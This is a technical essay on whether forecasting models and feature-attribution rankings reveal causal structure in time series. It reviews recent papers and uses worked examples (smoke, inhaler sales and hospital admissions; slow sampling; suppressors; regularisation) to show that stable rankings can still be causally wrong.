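The idea of finding causes through prediction goes back to the economist Clive Granger. Under his 1969 definition, one time series "Granger-causes" another if its past values improve forecasts of the other that already use all the other available information. Inhaler sales Granger-cause admissions only when the hospital doesn't record smoke.

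Halbert White and Xun Lu connected Granger causality with structural causes in 2010. As Wang and colleagues describe the result, if conditional exogeneity holds, then outside cases with probability zero, Granger causality is absent exactly when a structural cause is absent. The newer theorem uses the no-cancellation assumption to exclude these exceptions. It also replaces independence tests with a quantity that software can calculate from a trained model. These additions are useful, but the older result already drew its causal conclusion mainly from conditional exogeneity.

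The theorem applies to any model that fits the conditional distribution, not just transformers, and in many of the team's settings a simple convolutional network did about as well. The title *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* therefore overstates the theorem.

*Causal Local States* (Braun, Fischbach and colleagues, 2026) treats Granger causality as a way to select inputs. A variable's parents are enough for an ideal forecast, but adding non-parents does no harm in principle, so an accurate forecaster may well use inputs it doesn't need. The team therefore searches separately for the smallest set of inputs that forecasts each variable almost as well as possible. On 15 pairs of unconnected chaotic systems, with 90 variables in all, the search found over 80% of the links within systems and almost no false ones between them. A single model trained on all 90 variables could not forecast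 the data at all.

Even these links are predictive rather than strictly causal. Two variables in the same chaotic system can share information without acting on each other directly, and a link between them still counts as correct in the test.

### Accuracy on simulated data

Wang and colleagues measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of reported arrows that are real) with recall (the share of real arrows that the method reports). A perfect graph scores 1. In their base case, ten series influence each other linearly at lags of up to five steps, and each has about three parents. Datasets ranged from 50,000 to a million time steps. The table compares the transformer with two standard methods: PCMCI, which here uses a linear independence test, and VAR-LiNGAM, which assumes linear effects and non-Gaussian noise.

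| Simulated data | Transformer | PCMCI | VAR-LiNGAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.98 |
| Piecewise linear and monotonic | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Small neural networks, noise added | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.19 |
| Small neural networks, noise mixed in | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.19 |
| Monotonic | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| Two linear regimes, a million steps | 0.79 | 0.15 | 0.56 |
| Five linear regimes, a million steps | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
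| Ten linear regimes, a million steps | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.19 |

Random guessing scores about 0.05, so the transformer learned something about the graph in every row. It also did well with many series, scoring 0.58 with 100 series and nonlinear effects, while no other method scored above 0.18.

In the linear case, the transformer scored 0.95, the same as a perfect ranking would have. Recall was 1.00, so it missed no real arrows. Precision was 0.91, with an average of 2.7 false arrows, which implies that the selection rule picked thirty arrows (three for each series) when only about 27 existed.

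For monotonic functions built from sums of S-shaped curves, the score of 0.40 means that most of the reported arrows were false. The simulation satisfies the theorem's causal assumptions, so premise 3 probably failed because the network had not learned the conditional distribution well enough. The theorem's guarantee applies to an ideal forecaster and does not extend to a network trained on a finite dataset.

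In the data with several regimes, the series switches from one randomly drawn graph to another. Increasing the number of steps from 50,000 to a million raised the score for ten regimes only from 0.20 to 0.25. The network has more to learn when there are several regimes, and the current regime is also an unmeasured variable. The recent past of every series may contain information about it, which would violate conditional exogeneity. Giving the network the current regime as an input made learning more efficient.

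The team also added latent variables, and the score fell from 0.95 to 0.86 with three, 0.80 with five and 0.60 with ten. Recall stayed at 1.00 throughout. With ten latent variables, only about 13 real arrows remained between measured series, but the rule still picked thirty, so a perfect ranking would have scored about the same. The team interprets the drop as damage from latent confounding, but the scores don't measure how much harm the latent variables did.

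### Accuracy on more realistic data

CausalTime is a benchmark of realistic air-quality, traffic and medical time series with known causal graphs. Wang and colleagues report AUROC (another name for AUC), which is the chance that an arrow in the true graph scores higher than one absent from it.

| Method | Air quality | Traffic | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Simple two-layer network | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
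| Best earlier method on each dataset | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.82 |

This transformer had one layer and one attention head, and its training included a penalty that favoured sparse gradients, so the results don't show what forecasting alone would have found. Across five seeds, its AUROC had a standard deviation between 0.006 and 0.032, so its accuracy was quite stable even where it was moderate.

The team also tried Chronos-2, a large forecasting model that other researchers had trained on many kinds of series. Without further training, it forecast new linear series fairly well but recovered their graphs imperfectly. Fine-tuning improved both the forecasts and the recovered graphs.

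### Other evidence in favour

In *Causal-INSIGHT*, Redden, Wang and Li (2026) extract graphs from any trained forecaster by changing its inputs. They freeze the model, set one variable at the first time step to an extreme value, and record how far the forecast of every other variable moves. The largest movement in a variable's forecast gives the strength of the arrow to it from the changed variable, and the timing of that movement gives the lag. To choose the number of arrows, they hide the inputs that a candidate graph leaves out and balance the resulting forecast error against the size of the graph.

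With the best of four forecasters for each kind of data, F1 scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.86 on four small synthetic structures and were 0.73 on a ten-variable version of Lorenz-96, a chaotic system, and 0.67 on simulated brain scans. For CausalFormer, a transformer designed for causal discovery, the method hardly improved its choice of arrows (a median F1 gain of 0.014, not statistically significant), but it raised the share of correct lags by a median of 0.30.

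The results depended heavily on the forecaster. On Lorenz-96, the same procedure scored 0.73 with CausalFormer but only 0.48 to 0.55 with the other three networks, as one would expect if a graph can only be as good as the model it comes from. As a control, the team shuffled the measured movements before building the graphs. Accuracy collapsed on the larger brain-scan datasets but fell only a little on small systems, so some of the success on small systems comes from choosing a sensible number of arrows. Redden and colleagues assume no unobserved confounders and a roughly stationary process, and they say their graphs describe the model's dependencies, which may not hold in the world.

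In *Strong Correlations Induce Cause Only Predictions in Transformer Training*, Zhang, Zhang and Fang (2026) argue more directly that training can favour causes. They analyse a simplified transformer on a minimal causal chain. When the causal inputs are strongly correlated, the weights for the dominant causal direction grow quickly. Attention then shifts towards the causes and away from their descendants, so the trained model relies almost entirely on causes. They prove this under a condition on how dominant that direction is, and illustrate it on vision and language tasks.

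This result identifies the parents in a different way from the theorem. In data without a time order, an ideal predictor would use the target's effects as well as its causes. A model that ignores those effects departs from the ideal predictor, which violates premise 3 but brings the model closer to the causal graph. In forecasting, time order already excludes the target's effects, and the result gives no obvious protection against an input like inhaler sales.

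Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025) trained a GPT-style transformer to predict the next token in strings about linear causal models. It learned to answer counterfactual queries about models for which its training data included only noisy interventional data, and the researchers could decode the causal model from the transformer's activations. This is good evidence that next-token prediction can produce causal knowledge. But the training strings described the results of interventions, which ordinary hospital records don't contain.

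### An early claim that failed its controls

Lade, Jasti and colleagues (2026) trained Mamba, a sequence model that carries a compressed summary of the past, to predict the next step of a series. Multiplying its output and input weight matrices seemed to reveal the causal graph. They then ran five tests on their own claim and reported a negative result in *Prediction Bottlenecks Don't Discover Causal Structure (But Here's What They Actually Do)*.

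A plain linear model did as well as or better than Mamba on all six synthetic datasets. On a three-variable Lorenz system, for example, its AUROC was 0.94 and Mamba's was 0.52. Lasso, a linear regression that pushes small weights to zero, also did better. In 48 runs, a bottleneck model of the same general design beat the best tuned linear method at finding the graph six times and never beat it at forecasting. On Lorenz-96, PCMCI scored 0.986, a simple Granger test 0.979 and Mamba 0.722.

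The fourth test re-examined the finding that adding interventional data seemed to help the bottleneck model more than Lasso in all 12 configurations ($p < 10^{-5}$ over 20 seeds). Adding that data had also made the dataset larger. Compared with ordinary data of the same total size, the model's gain was only 0.03 to 0.05. The "interventions" had also replaced a variable with fresh random values at every step. When the team held the variable constant instead, the advantage over Lasso averaged 0.002 and was significant in just three configurations. In the fifth test, the simple Granger method showed the remaining gain too, and with 30 variables its gain was larger.

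The original effect had appeared with five seeds and again with twenty. As Lade and colleagues point out, more seeds make a measurement more precise but can't reveal a missing control. The same applies to the spread of ranks across seeds.

Still, their results are weaker evidence against inferring causes from prediction than the title suggests. For a linear model, the product of the two weight matrices equals the gradient and recovered linear graphs almost perfectly. For Mamba, the product skips everything between the input and output layers, so it was doubtful from the start that it reflected the model's sensitivities. The bottleneck models also forecast poorly in the 48-run comparison, which undermines premise 3. The Granger test and Lasso, which did much better on Lorenz-96, also infer causal arrows from how useful variables are for prediction.

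### Equal forecasts, different sensitivities

A low forecast error is the usual evidence for premise 3. Wang and Liu (2026), in *Forecasting Is Not Attribution*, show how weak that evidence can be. They study marketing mix models, which companies use to forecast sales and to divide credit for them among advertising channels. Their model takes a graph as input along with the data, and information can pass between variables only along the graph's arrows.

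The team simulated data with a known causal graph and replaced one variable's history at a time, for example with its average. They then checked whether the forecasts that changed most were for the variables that the replaced variable actually influences. An alignment score of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 is about what chance would produce.

| Graph given to the model | Seven-step forecast error | Alignment with the true graph |
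|---|---|---|
| True graph | 0.004 | 0.807 |
| No arrows | 0.004 | −0.005 |
| Every possible arrow | 0.004 | −0.047 |
| Learned arrows, selected for stability | 0.004 | 0.091 |
| Top learned arrows, true number known | 0.005 | 0.077 |

Some of these alignments follow from the design. When the graph has no arrows, changing one variable can't affect another's forecast, so alignment must be near zero. Using the true graph likewise directs influence along the right arrows. The equal forecast errors are more important. Evidently the target's own past and other shared information were nearly enough for a good forecast, so the error could not distinguish models with completely different sensitivities.

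Wang and Liu explain this with two models that make the same predictions for every history in the data but different predictions for an altered history. Suppose a company always raises its television and online budgets together. The data then contain no case where only one of them changes, so forecast error does not constrain what a model predicts for such a case. The theorem's rectangle condition excludes this kind of gap.

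A further experiment shows that the model could use a correct graph. On a second simulated dataset, the learned graph contained all 110 possible arrows, and alignment was −0.044. Giving the same trained model the true graph raised alignment to 0.894 but also raised forecast error slightly, from 0.336 to 0.360, so someone choosing between the graphs by forecast error would have kept the wrong one.

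Selecting for stability did not solve the problem either. Keeping only arrows that met a 60% recurrence threshold gave an alignment of 0.091 on the first dataset and −0.048 on the second. The learned scores were already poor, since even knowing the true number of arrows barely helped, so this result does not show how well stability works when the scores are good. Wang and Liu suggest that an arrow can recur because of seasonal patterns, a series' dependence on its own past, or advertising channels whose spending rises and falls together.

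## Stable rankings that get the causal graph wrong

Arrows that recur for reasons like these recur even more reliably in a larger dataset. Suppose an analyst reads a model's weight $\hat w$ on some input as an estimate of that input's causal effect $\theta$. Let $w$ be the weight that the model would reach with unlimited data. If $\hat w$ equals $w$ on average, the expected squared error is

$$E\bigl[(\hat w - \theta)^2\bigr] = (w - \theta)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\hat w).$$

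Estimation error includes variance and systematic error. The variance usually shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of observations, and rank spread across resampled datasets reflects only the variance. Systematic error doesn't depend on the amount of data, so a ranking can be stable across resampled datasets and still be wrong.

More data can make a model rank the wrong inputs more consistently. It brings the model closer to the real conditional distribution (premise 3), but that distribution may depend on inputs that aren't parents, in which case premise 4 fails.

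### An unmeasured common cause

Inhaler sales outrank pollen on most days because both sales and admissions depend on smoke. A version with rounder numbers shows what happens across resampled datasets:

- U := noise (variance 1), which nobody measures
- X := U + noise (variance 0.25)
- Z := noise (variance 1)
- Y := 0.5 × Z + U + noise (variance 1)

U affects X first and Y one step later, so X helps forecast Y. But Z is the only measured parent of Y, and X causes nothing. The best estimate of U from X is 0.8X, where 0.8 is the covariance of U and X (1) divided by the variance of X (1.25). The best forecast of Y is therefore 0.8X + 0.5Z, with an error variance of 1.2.

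With $n$ observations, linear regression estimates the weight on X with variance $1.2/(1.25n) = 0.96/n$ and the weight on Z with variance $1.2/n$. X and Z are independent, so the difference between the two estimates has variance $2.16/n$. The chance that X gets the larger weight is then about

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.8-0.5}{\sqrt{2.16/n}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

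| Observations | Standard deviation of X's weight | Typical error of X's weight as a causal effect | Datasets that rank X above Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.098 | 0.806 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 0.031 | 0.801 | practically all |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.800 | practically all |

The standard deviation falls to a tenth of its original size, while the error barely changes. With 100 observations, an analyst who resampled the data would occasionally see Z come first, but with 1,000 they would no longer get that hint.

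Conditional exogeneity fails here because X carries information about U. The ranking stays stable because the relation between X and U is a fixed part of the process, so every dataset contains it. If the noise in X has variance $\tau^2$, the weight on X is $1/(1+\tau^2)$, which exceeds 0.5 whenever $\tau^2$ is below 1. In a large enough dataset, X would therefore outrank the real cause even if nearly half of its variance were noise.

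### The experiment with latent variables

Wang and colleagues' transformer became less accurate when they added latent variables, but the fixed quota of thirty arrows, three for each measured series, could explain the drop by itself. The full results fit this explanation at every number of latent variables.

| Latent variables | Precision | Recall | False arrows | Real arrows, if the rule picked thirty |
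|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 2.7 | 27.3 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 7.3 | 22.7 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 16.7 | 13.3 |

In every row, dividing the last column by thirty gives the reported precision, so a perfect ranking would have done no better.

Results from another method in the same experiment support this count. With ten latent variables, DYNOTEARS, which fits a linear model and penalises extra arrows, found 87% of the real arrows and missed an average of 1.7, which implies about 13 in total. The number of real arrows probably fell because the simulation gives each series about three parents and some of those parents were latent variables. *Data Generating Process to Evaluate Causal Discovery Techniques for Time Series Data* (Lawrence, Kaiser and colleagues, 2021) describes the simulator and reports a test that also kept ten measured series while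 adding up to 20 latent ones.

The perfect recall means that latent variables never pushed a real parent out of a target's top three. But it doesn't show whether a non-parent ever ranked above a real parent, which is what matters for reading a ranking causally. With ten latent variables, each series had only 1.3 measured parents on average. An input like X could have ranked first for many targets, with the real parents in second and third place, and recall would still have been 1.00.

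Methods that choose their own number of arrows give better evidence. PCMCI's false arrows rose from 25 to 53 while the number of real arrows halved, so the latent variables created misleading associations. But DYNOTEARS reported no false arrows at any number of latent variables. This suggests the misleading associations were mostly weaker than the real effects. If so, the transformer's ranking may have been largely correct.

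These simulations are also fairly mild, because by default the latent variables have no memory. A latent variable without memory creates a false lagged arrow only if it affects one series sooner than another. A latent variable that persists, such as smoke that hangs over a town for a week, could create false lagged arrows in many more situations.

Wang and colleagues also pass the transformer's graph to L-PCMCI, an algorithm that allows for latent variables, and report much higher accuracy. Some of that gain may be unrelated to confounding, since deleting surplus arrows would raise precision anyway.

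### An effect used as a predictor

A predictor can also give a cause less weight than an effect. Take a cause X with variance 1 and let

- Y := X + noise (variance 1)
- Z := Y + noise (variance 0.25)

Someone who wants to predict Y has two clues. X gives the value of Y to within noise of variance 1, and Z gives it to within noise of variance 0.25. The best prediction weights the clues in inverse proportion to these variances:

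$$E(Y \mid X, Z) = 0.2\,X + 0.8\,Z.$$

Raising X by one unit raises Y by one unit, but X gets a weight of only 0.2. Z gets 0.8, even though it is an effect of Y and raising it doesn't change Y. With just 100 observations, the gap between the estimated weights has a standard deviation of about 0.09, so Z ranks above X in practically every dataset. Measuring Z more precisely would make X look even less important, because the weight on X approaches zero as the noise in Z does.

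Here premise 4 fails because the distribution of Y, given everything the analyst measured, depends on one of Y's effects. Vowels found the same problem in random forests and neural networks, and recommended examining the mutual information between each variable and the outcome, or using causal-discovery methods. Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another. In this example it would show that X matters, since X has a correlation of 0.71 with Y, but it would still rank Z first, since Z's correlation with Y is 0.94.

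Time order should keep effects of the outcome out of a forecaster's inputs, but only if the dates are right. Suppose the hospital files each steroid prescription under the day the patient's symptoms began. Today's prescriptions then include some for people who will be admitted tomorrow, which makes them extremely useful for predicting admissions. Every resampled dataset follows the same filing rule, so prescriptions would rank high in each one. Duplicated answers had a similar effect in the tutoring data of Padi and colleagues.

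### Slow sampling

A forecaster can favour the wrong variable even when the hospital measures everything, if it doesn't measure often enough. Suppose that, unlike in the earlier ozone example, nothing acts within a single time step: traffic raises ozone twelve hours later, and ozone raises admissions twelve hours after that. In half-day steps,

$$\text{Ozone}_t := \text{Traffic}_{t-1} + \text{noise}, \qquad \text{Admissions}_t := \text{Ozone}_{t-1} + \text{noise}.$$

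The hospital takes all its readings at midnight, so it sees every second step. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

$$\text{Admissions}_t = \text{Traffic}_{t-2} + \text{noise}.$$

The best forecast from last night's readings gives traffic a weight of 1 and ozone a weight of 0. This ranking stays the same across days, seeds and large datasets, even though ozone is what makes people ill.

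The ranking is correct about last night's ozone reading, which has no effect on tonight's admissions because the ozone that matters came at midday. But it would be a mistake to conclude that ozone in general has no effect, and that mistake could lead a town to reject a measure that lowers ozone without reducing traffic.

Aggregating data into daily totals causes a different problem, because it can make one-way causation look like feedback. Suppose each emergency call leads to an admission exactly one hour later, and admissions never cause calls. Yesterday's calls minus yesterday's admissions then equals the calls in yesterday's last hour minus the calls in the hour before yesterday began. If busy hours tend to follow busy hours, this difference helps to forecast today's calls. A forecaster will therefore use past admissions to predict calls, and the graph will contain a loop. *The Granularity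 Paradox* (2026) cites a general version of this result from Tiao and Wei (1976).

*On the Three Demons in Causality in Finance* (2024) notes that financial data usually aggregate faster processes. Abavisani, Solovyeva and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Graph Recovery in Neuroimaging through Answer Set Programming* that with slow sampling, several causal graphs are often equally possible. A method may return the same graph every time only because it always selects among these graphs in the same way.

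Sampling faster can make a causal link harder to detect when the test looks back a fixed number of observations. In *Rethinking Chronological Causal Discovery with Signal Processing*, Butler, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) simulated one signal that influences another after about 50 time steps. Their Granger tests could not reliably find the link unless the window covered at least 50 steps. They then fixed the window at five lags and thinned the data. The test worked best when they kept roughly one in every 10 to 50 observations, because the delay then fell inside the window. Choosing such a rate requires knowing the delay in advance, which an analyst usually doesn't.

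Butler and colleagues also argue that effects within a single time step are often artefacts of slow sampling, since every real influence takes some time. The theorem assumes that no such effects exist, and whether that holds depends partly on the sampling rate.

### Proxies with less error than the cause

A proxy is a variable that stands in for another because the two are correlated. It can outrank a cause in the dataset if that cause is poorly measured. Suppose pollen in the air has variance 1 and directly raises hospital admissions. The hospital's pollen station measures the pollen level with an error of variance 1. Local web searches for "hay fever" also follow the pollen level, with an error of variance 0.25, but have no effect on admissions.

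The best estimate of the true pollen level is

$$\tfrac{1}{6}\,\text{Station} + \tfrac{4}{6}\,\text{Searches},$$

so searches get four times the weight of the pollen reading. The ratio of the two weights is always the inverse of the ratio of the error variances. If admissions equal pollen plus noise of variance 1, searches would come first in about 99% of datasets with 100 days.

Formally, this is another case of latent confounding. The true parent is the amount of pollen in the air, which nobody records exactly and which affects both the station's readings and the searches. The analyst may not notice the confounding, because the dataset has a column called "pollen". If the station measured pollen perfectly, the model would give the searches no weight.

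Geneticists face the problem on a large scale, because people tend to inherit neighbouring genetic variants together. In *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths*, Niwarthana, Tan and Rajapakse (2026) state that no method can distinguish a causal variant from one in tight linkage with it. They tested their attribution method on simulated people whose genomes came from real human sequences, and chose 30 variants as the causes. They scored its rankings by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.018 for a random one. With 2,000 people, the method scored 0.57, or 0.71 when they also gave credit for close proxies of the causal variants.

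In the simulation with 200 people, the strict score was only 0.19, and the ranking missed most of the causes. In a separate test on a similarly sized group of 217 real people, some with Parkinson's disease, the method's attributions were quite stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.83 across five training seeds. The researchers therefore warn against relying on the ranking to identify individual variants.

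Their results also give some evidence in favour of stability. Among the six attribution methods with both a stability score and a recovery score, those with more stable rankings on the real data tended to recover more causes in the simulation (rank correlation 0.89 at 200 people). Six methods is a small sample, and all of them could confuse a cause with its proxy, but here stability was a reasonable guide to which method was better.

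### Colliders and suppressors

Some inputs rank high although they have no association with the target whatsoever. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a diabetes test. Blood glucose $G$ depends on the carbohydrates eaten, $C$, and on whether the patient has diabetes ($Y = 1$) or not ($Y = 0$):

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + \text{noise}.$$

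In the simulation, 15% of patients have diabetes, the average breakfast contains 60 grams of carbohydrates, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. What patients eat for breakfast is unrelated to whether they have diabetes, but it changes how likely diabetes is given their glucose reading. At a reading of 125, a patient who ate 20 grams of carbohydrates has about a 96% probability of diabetes, because breakfast explains little of the reading. For a patient who ate 100 grams, the probability is below 0.01%, because breakfast explains the whole rise.

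A good predictor therefore has to use the carbohydrates eaten at breakfast. The log-odds of diabetes rise by 0.4 for each unit of glucose and fall by 0.16 for each gram of carbohydrates, and these gradients are the same for every patient. The Shapley values for carbohydrates are negative too, as if a large breakfast protected people from diabetes.

Glucose is a collider here, a variable with arrows coming in from two others, like the ward's overtime hours in an earlier example. Breakfast is a suppressor because it helps the predictor by removing irrelevant variation from another input. According to *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024), various popular attribution methods systematically give importance to suppressors, although for Shapley values this can depend on how the method handles hidden inputs.

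Glucose is an effect of diabetes, so time order would exclude this exact case from a forecaster. But a latent confounder can let suppressors back in. Suppose pharmacies hold promotions at random, and the hospital records them:

$$\text{Sales} := 2 \times \text{Smoke} + \text{Promotion} + \text{noise}.$$

To judge how much smoke there is, the forecaster should subtract the promotion from the sales. The best forecast becomes

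$$1.2\,\text{Sales} - 1.2\,\text{Promotion} + 1.0\,\text{Pollen} + 0.5\,\text{Temperature}.$$

With one more variable recorded, two inputs that don't cause admissions now outrank both real causes. One of them, promotions, isn't even correlated with admissions. If promotions have variance 1, they outrank pollen in about 99% of 1,000-day datasets.

Martin and Haufe propose a modified Shapley value to remove this bias. The usual version asks how much input $X_j$ changes the prediction when someone has observed a set $S$ of other inputs. Theirs asks how much it changes the prediction when someone has set those inputs by intervention:

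$$I_{do(S)}(X_j) = E[Y \mid X_j, do(S)] - E[Y \mid do(S)].$$

If a doctor set the patient's glucose to 125, the reading would no longer carry information about breakfast or diabetes. Breakfast then gets a score of exactly zero, and its usefulness counts towards glucose's score instead.

They also simulated diabetes patients with data on body-mass index (BMI) and two blood-sugar measurements. By itself, a high BMI went with a higher risk of diabetes, but its ordinary Shapley value was negative because both blood-sugar measurements acted as colliders, while its modified value was positive. In 3,000 random linear models, observing a variable that acted mainly as a collider usually changed another input's weight considerably, but setting that variable by intervention did not change the weight.

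Computing the modified value requires the causal graph, which someone trying to infer causes from a ranking doesn't have. For their linear models, Martin and Haufe recovered the graph with an algorithm that relies on non-Gaussian noise, but they acknowledge that finding a valid graph is generally difficult. Their method removes suppressors but still gives glucose a high score, so the remaining ranking is not a list of causes.

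Scoring each input by itself would avoid crediting suppressors and wouldn't require a graph, but it would miss causes that work only in combination. If Y is the product of two independent inputs that are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, knowing just one input doesn't help predict Y.

### Errors that every training run shares

A perfect predictor would also make the mistakes described so far. Other errors come from training, and they remain stable when every run has the same bias. A simple example of such a bias is regularisation, a penalty on complexity that helps models predict new data well.

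Suppose Y depends on two independent causes, A and B, each with a true weight of 1. The dataset also contains S, which is always exactly A + B and has no effect on Y. Any weights that satisfy

$$w_A + w_S = 1, \qquad w_B + w_S = 1$$

give the same forecasts. The true weights are 1, 1 and 0 for A, B and S. Ridge regression penalises the sum of the squared weights, so a light penalty leads to ⅓, ⅓ and ⅔. Lasso penalises the sum of the absolute weights, which leads to 0, 0 and 1. Both methods rank the summary above the two causes. Rescaling all three inputs to the same standard deviation doesn't change that.

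Without the penalty, different training runs could end up with different weights, and the analyst could tell from their disagreement that the data can't separate the three inputs. The penalty picks out a single set of weights, so the runs agree and the ranking is stable, but in this example that choice of weights also makes the ranking wrong.

Neural networks also tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones, even without an explicit penalty, a tendency called simplicity bias. If an easily learned input predicts the target well in the training data without causing it, a network may rely on that input, known as a shortcut, and learn little about the real causes. The shortcut is just as easy to learn with a different seed, so retrained networks may rely on it too.

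The architecture can have a similar effect. Wang and colleagues say their transformer's bias toward recent time steps comes partly from causal masking, which prevents the network from using later time steps when it predicts earlier ones.

The transformer's training probably contributes. It learns to predict every step in its window, including early steps for which it has only part of the past as input. With a window of two steps, half of these training predictions can use only the latest step. In those predictions, the latest value of a slowly changing series is the best available proxy for an older value that actually matters. The network uses the same parameters when it has the full window, so it may still rely partly on the latest value.

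Ten more transformers with different seeds would all have the same training procedure. A convolutional network that always sees the whole window might not share the bias, so disagreement between it and the transformers would be informative. Agreement would rule out less, because both kinds of network would still learn from the same inhaler sales records.

### Which customers renew?

Several of these errors can easily occur together in business data. *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, by Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, describes a company that wants to know why customers renew their subscriptions. The article is part of the documentation for SHAP, and Scott Lundberg, a co-creator of the software, is a coauthor.

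The team simulated 10,000 customers, so they know the true effects. They trained an XGBoost model to predict renewal from eight features. Two other variables remained hidden: how much a customer needs the product, and how many bugs the customer encounters. These were the three features with the highest average importance:

| Feature | Relation to renewal in the model | True effect on renewal | Source of the error |
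|---|---|---|---|
| Discount | Negative | Slightly positive | Sales staff offer larger discounts to customers who need the product less |
| Advertising spend | Positive | None | The company spends more on active users and recent upgraders, who renew more often anyway |
| Bugs reported | Positive | None | Customers who need the product use it more and report more bugs |

The other five features all affect renewal in the simulation. The only two features with no effect on renewal both reached the top three.

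Discount is a real cause and belongs high in the ranking, but the model gets the sign of its effect wrong. An attribution ranking wouldn't reveal this, because ranking by size discards the sign. The model gets the effect of the regional economy right because the economy varies independently of everything else in the simulation.

Dillon and colleagues trained one model and did not measure how much its ranking varies. Because they simulated the data, we know that the errors for discounts and bug reports come from the customer's hidden need for the product. Those errors would remain even with data on a million customers.

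Advertising, by contrast, depends only on usage, recent upgrades and chance. Since the dataset includes both usage and upgrades, an ideal predictor would ignore advertising. The real model uses it because it summarises two causes in one feature, much like S in the example above. With enough data and a flexible enough model, its reliance on advertising should shrink.

The team tried to correct the estimates with double machine learning, and the results fit this distinction. The method predicts both the feature of interest and the outcome from all the other features, then checks whether the unexplained parts of the two are related. For advertising, it correctly found no evidence of an effect ($p = 0.85$). For discounts, it wrongly estimated a large negative effect, because adjusting for the recorded features could not remove the influence of an unrecorded need. A company that trusted this estimate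 would cut discounts, even though they help it keep customers.

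## How much a stable ranking should raise confidence

Inhaler sales and bug reports show that a false edge can keep a high and steady rank. That doesn't make steadiness worthless as evidence. A medical test can be useful even though some healthy people test positive, and what matters is how often true edges are steady compared with false ones. Bayes' rule puts the two rates together:

$$\frac{P(\text{true} \mid \text{steady})}{P(\text{false} \mid \text{steady})} = \frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})} \times \frac{P(\text{steady} \mid \text{true})}{P(\text{steady} \mid \text{false})}.$$

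The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. A low rank spread should raise confidence in the edge if this ratio is above 1 and leave that confidence unchanged if the ratio is 1.

This example covers only candidate edges with a high mean rank, since an input that consistently ranks last also has a low spread. Suppose that 30% of these candidates are true edges and that 90% of the true edges have a low spread. All the percentages here are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones. If 10% of the false edges also have a low spread, true edges are 9 times as likely as false ones to have it, and the probability that a low-spread edge is true rises from 0.3 to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07) = 0.79. If 80% of the false edges have a low spread, the ratio is only 1.125 and the probability is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.56) = 0.33.

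The ratio can fall below 1. In a field where many causes switch on and off, like traffic near the tunnel, perhaps only half of the true edges would be steady. If 80% of false edges were steady, a low spread would lower the probability that an edge is true from 0.3 to 0.21.

### Random and systematic error

False edges that come from noise in one dataset usually lose their rank in the next, so the illustrative 10% figure is plausible when most false edges are of this kind. The 80% figure is plausible when most false edges have a lasting cause, such as unmeasured smoke, and so keep their rank across datasets.

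The difference grows when the analyst repeats the check on fresh datasets. Suppose a true edge is steady in each dataset with probability 90%, independently of the other datasets. The table shows the probability that an edge is true after it has been steady in every dataset so far.

| Why false edges are steady | One dataset | Two datasets | Three datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| By chance, with probability 10% in each dataset | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.997 |
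| One false edge in nine has a lasting cause and behaves like a true edge; the others are never steady | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Eight false edges in nine have a lasting cause | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The first two rows agree after one dataset, because one ninth of 90% is 10%. Further datasets help only in the first row. In the second row, the first dataset has already removed every false edge that chance could remove, and the remaining false edges pass the next check as often as true edges do.

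### Twenty-five models that count as one

Retrained models are weaker witnesses than fresh datasets, because they all learn from the same records. Suppose each of $n$ models gives an input a score with variance $\sigma^2$, and any two scores have correlation $r$. The variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl(1 + (n-1)r\bigr), \qquad \text{so the } n \text{ models are worth} \qquad \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

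independent ones. With $r = 0.9$, the 25 models that Caraker and colleagues recommend are worth about 1.1, and a million models would be worth hardly more, because the limit is $1/r$.

For an input's average score, this correlation is the variance due to the dataset divided by the total variance due to the dataset and the seed. If the dataset accounts for 0.9 of the variance in a single model's score and the seed for 0.1, averaging 25 models reduces the seed's part to 0.004, so the correlation is 0.9/0.904, or about 0.996.

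The formula concerns only the variance of an average, though. Smoke moves the weight on inhaler sales from 0 to 1.2 in every dataset, and this constant error doesn't affect $r$. Twenty-five networks trained on 25 separate datasets would have $r = 0$ and count as 25 independent models, but they would all still rank sales first. The 1.1 also isn't the number of times to apply a likelihood ratio. Updating on the models' agreement would require knowing how often they agree on true edges and on false ones.

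Marx, Park and colleagues (2023), in *But Are You Sure?*, give a small example of models sharing an error that comes from chance patterns in one dataset. In their simulation, the outcome depends only on the first of three inputs, but the second is highly correlated with it. They drew 100 subsamples from one dataset and fitted a linear model to each. The models consistently understated the first input's importance. Subsampling shows how much results vary around the full dataset's estimate, which may itself be wrong.

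They propose collecting every model whose error is close enough to the lowest one achieved, and reporting the full range of these models' explanations. Under stated conditions, the range contains the best possible model's explanation with a chosen probability, such as 95%. In the hospital example, this guarantee would apply to the weight of 1.2 on inhaler sales, while the causal effect, which is zero, could lie well outside the range.

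### Does agreement indicate truth?

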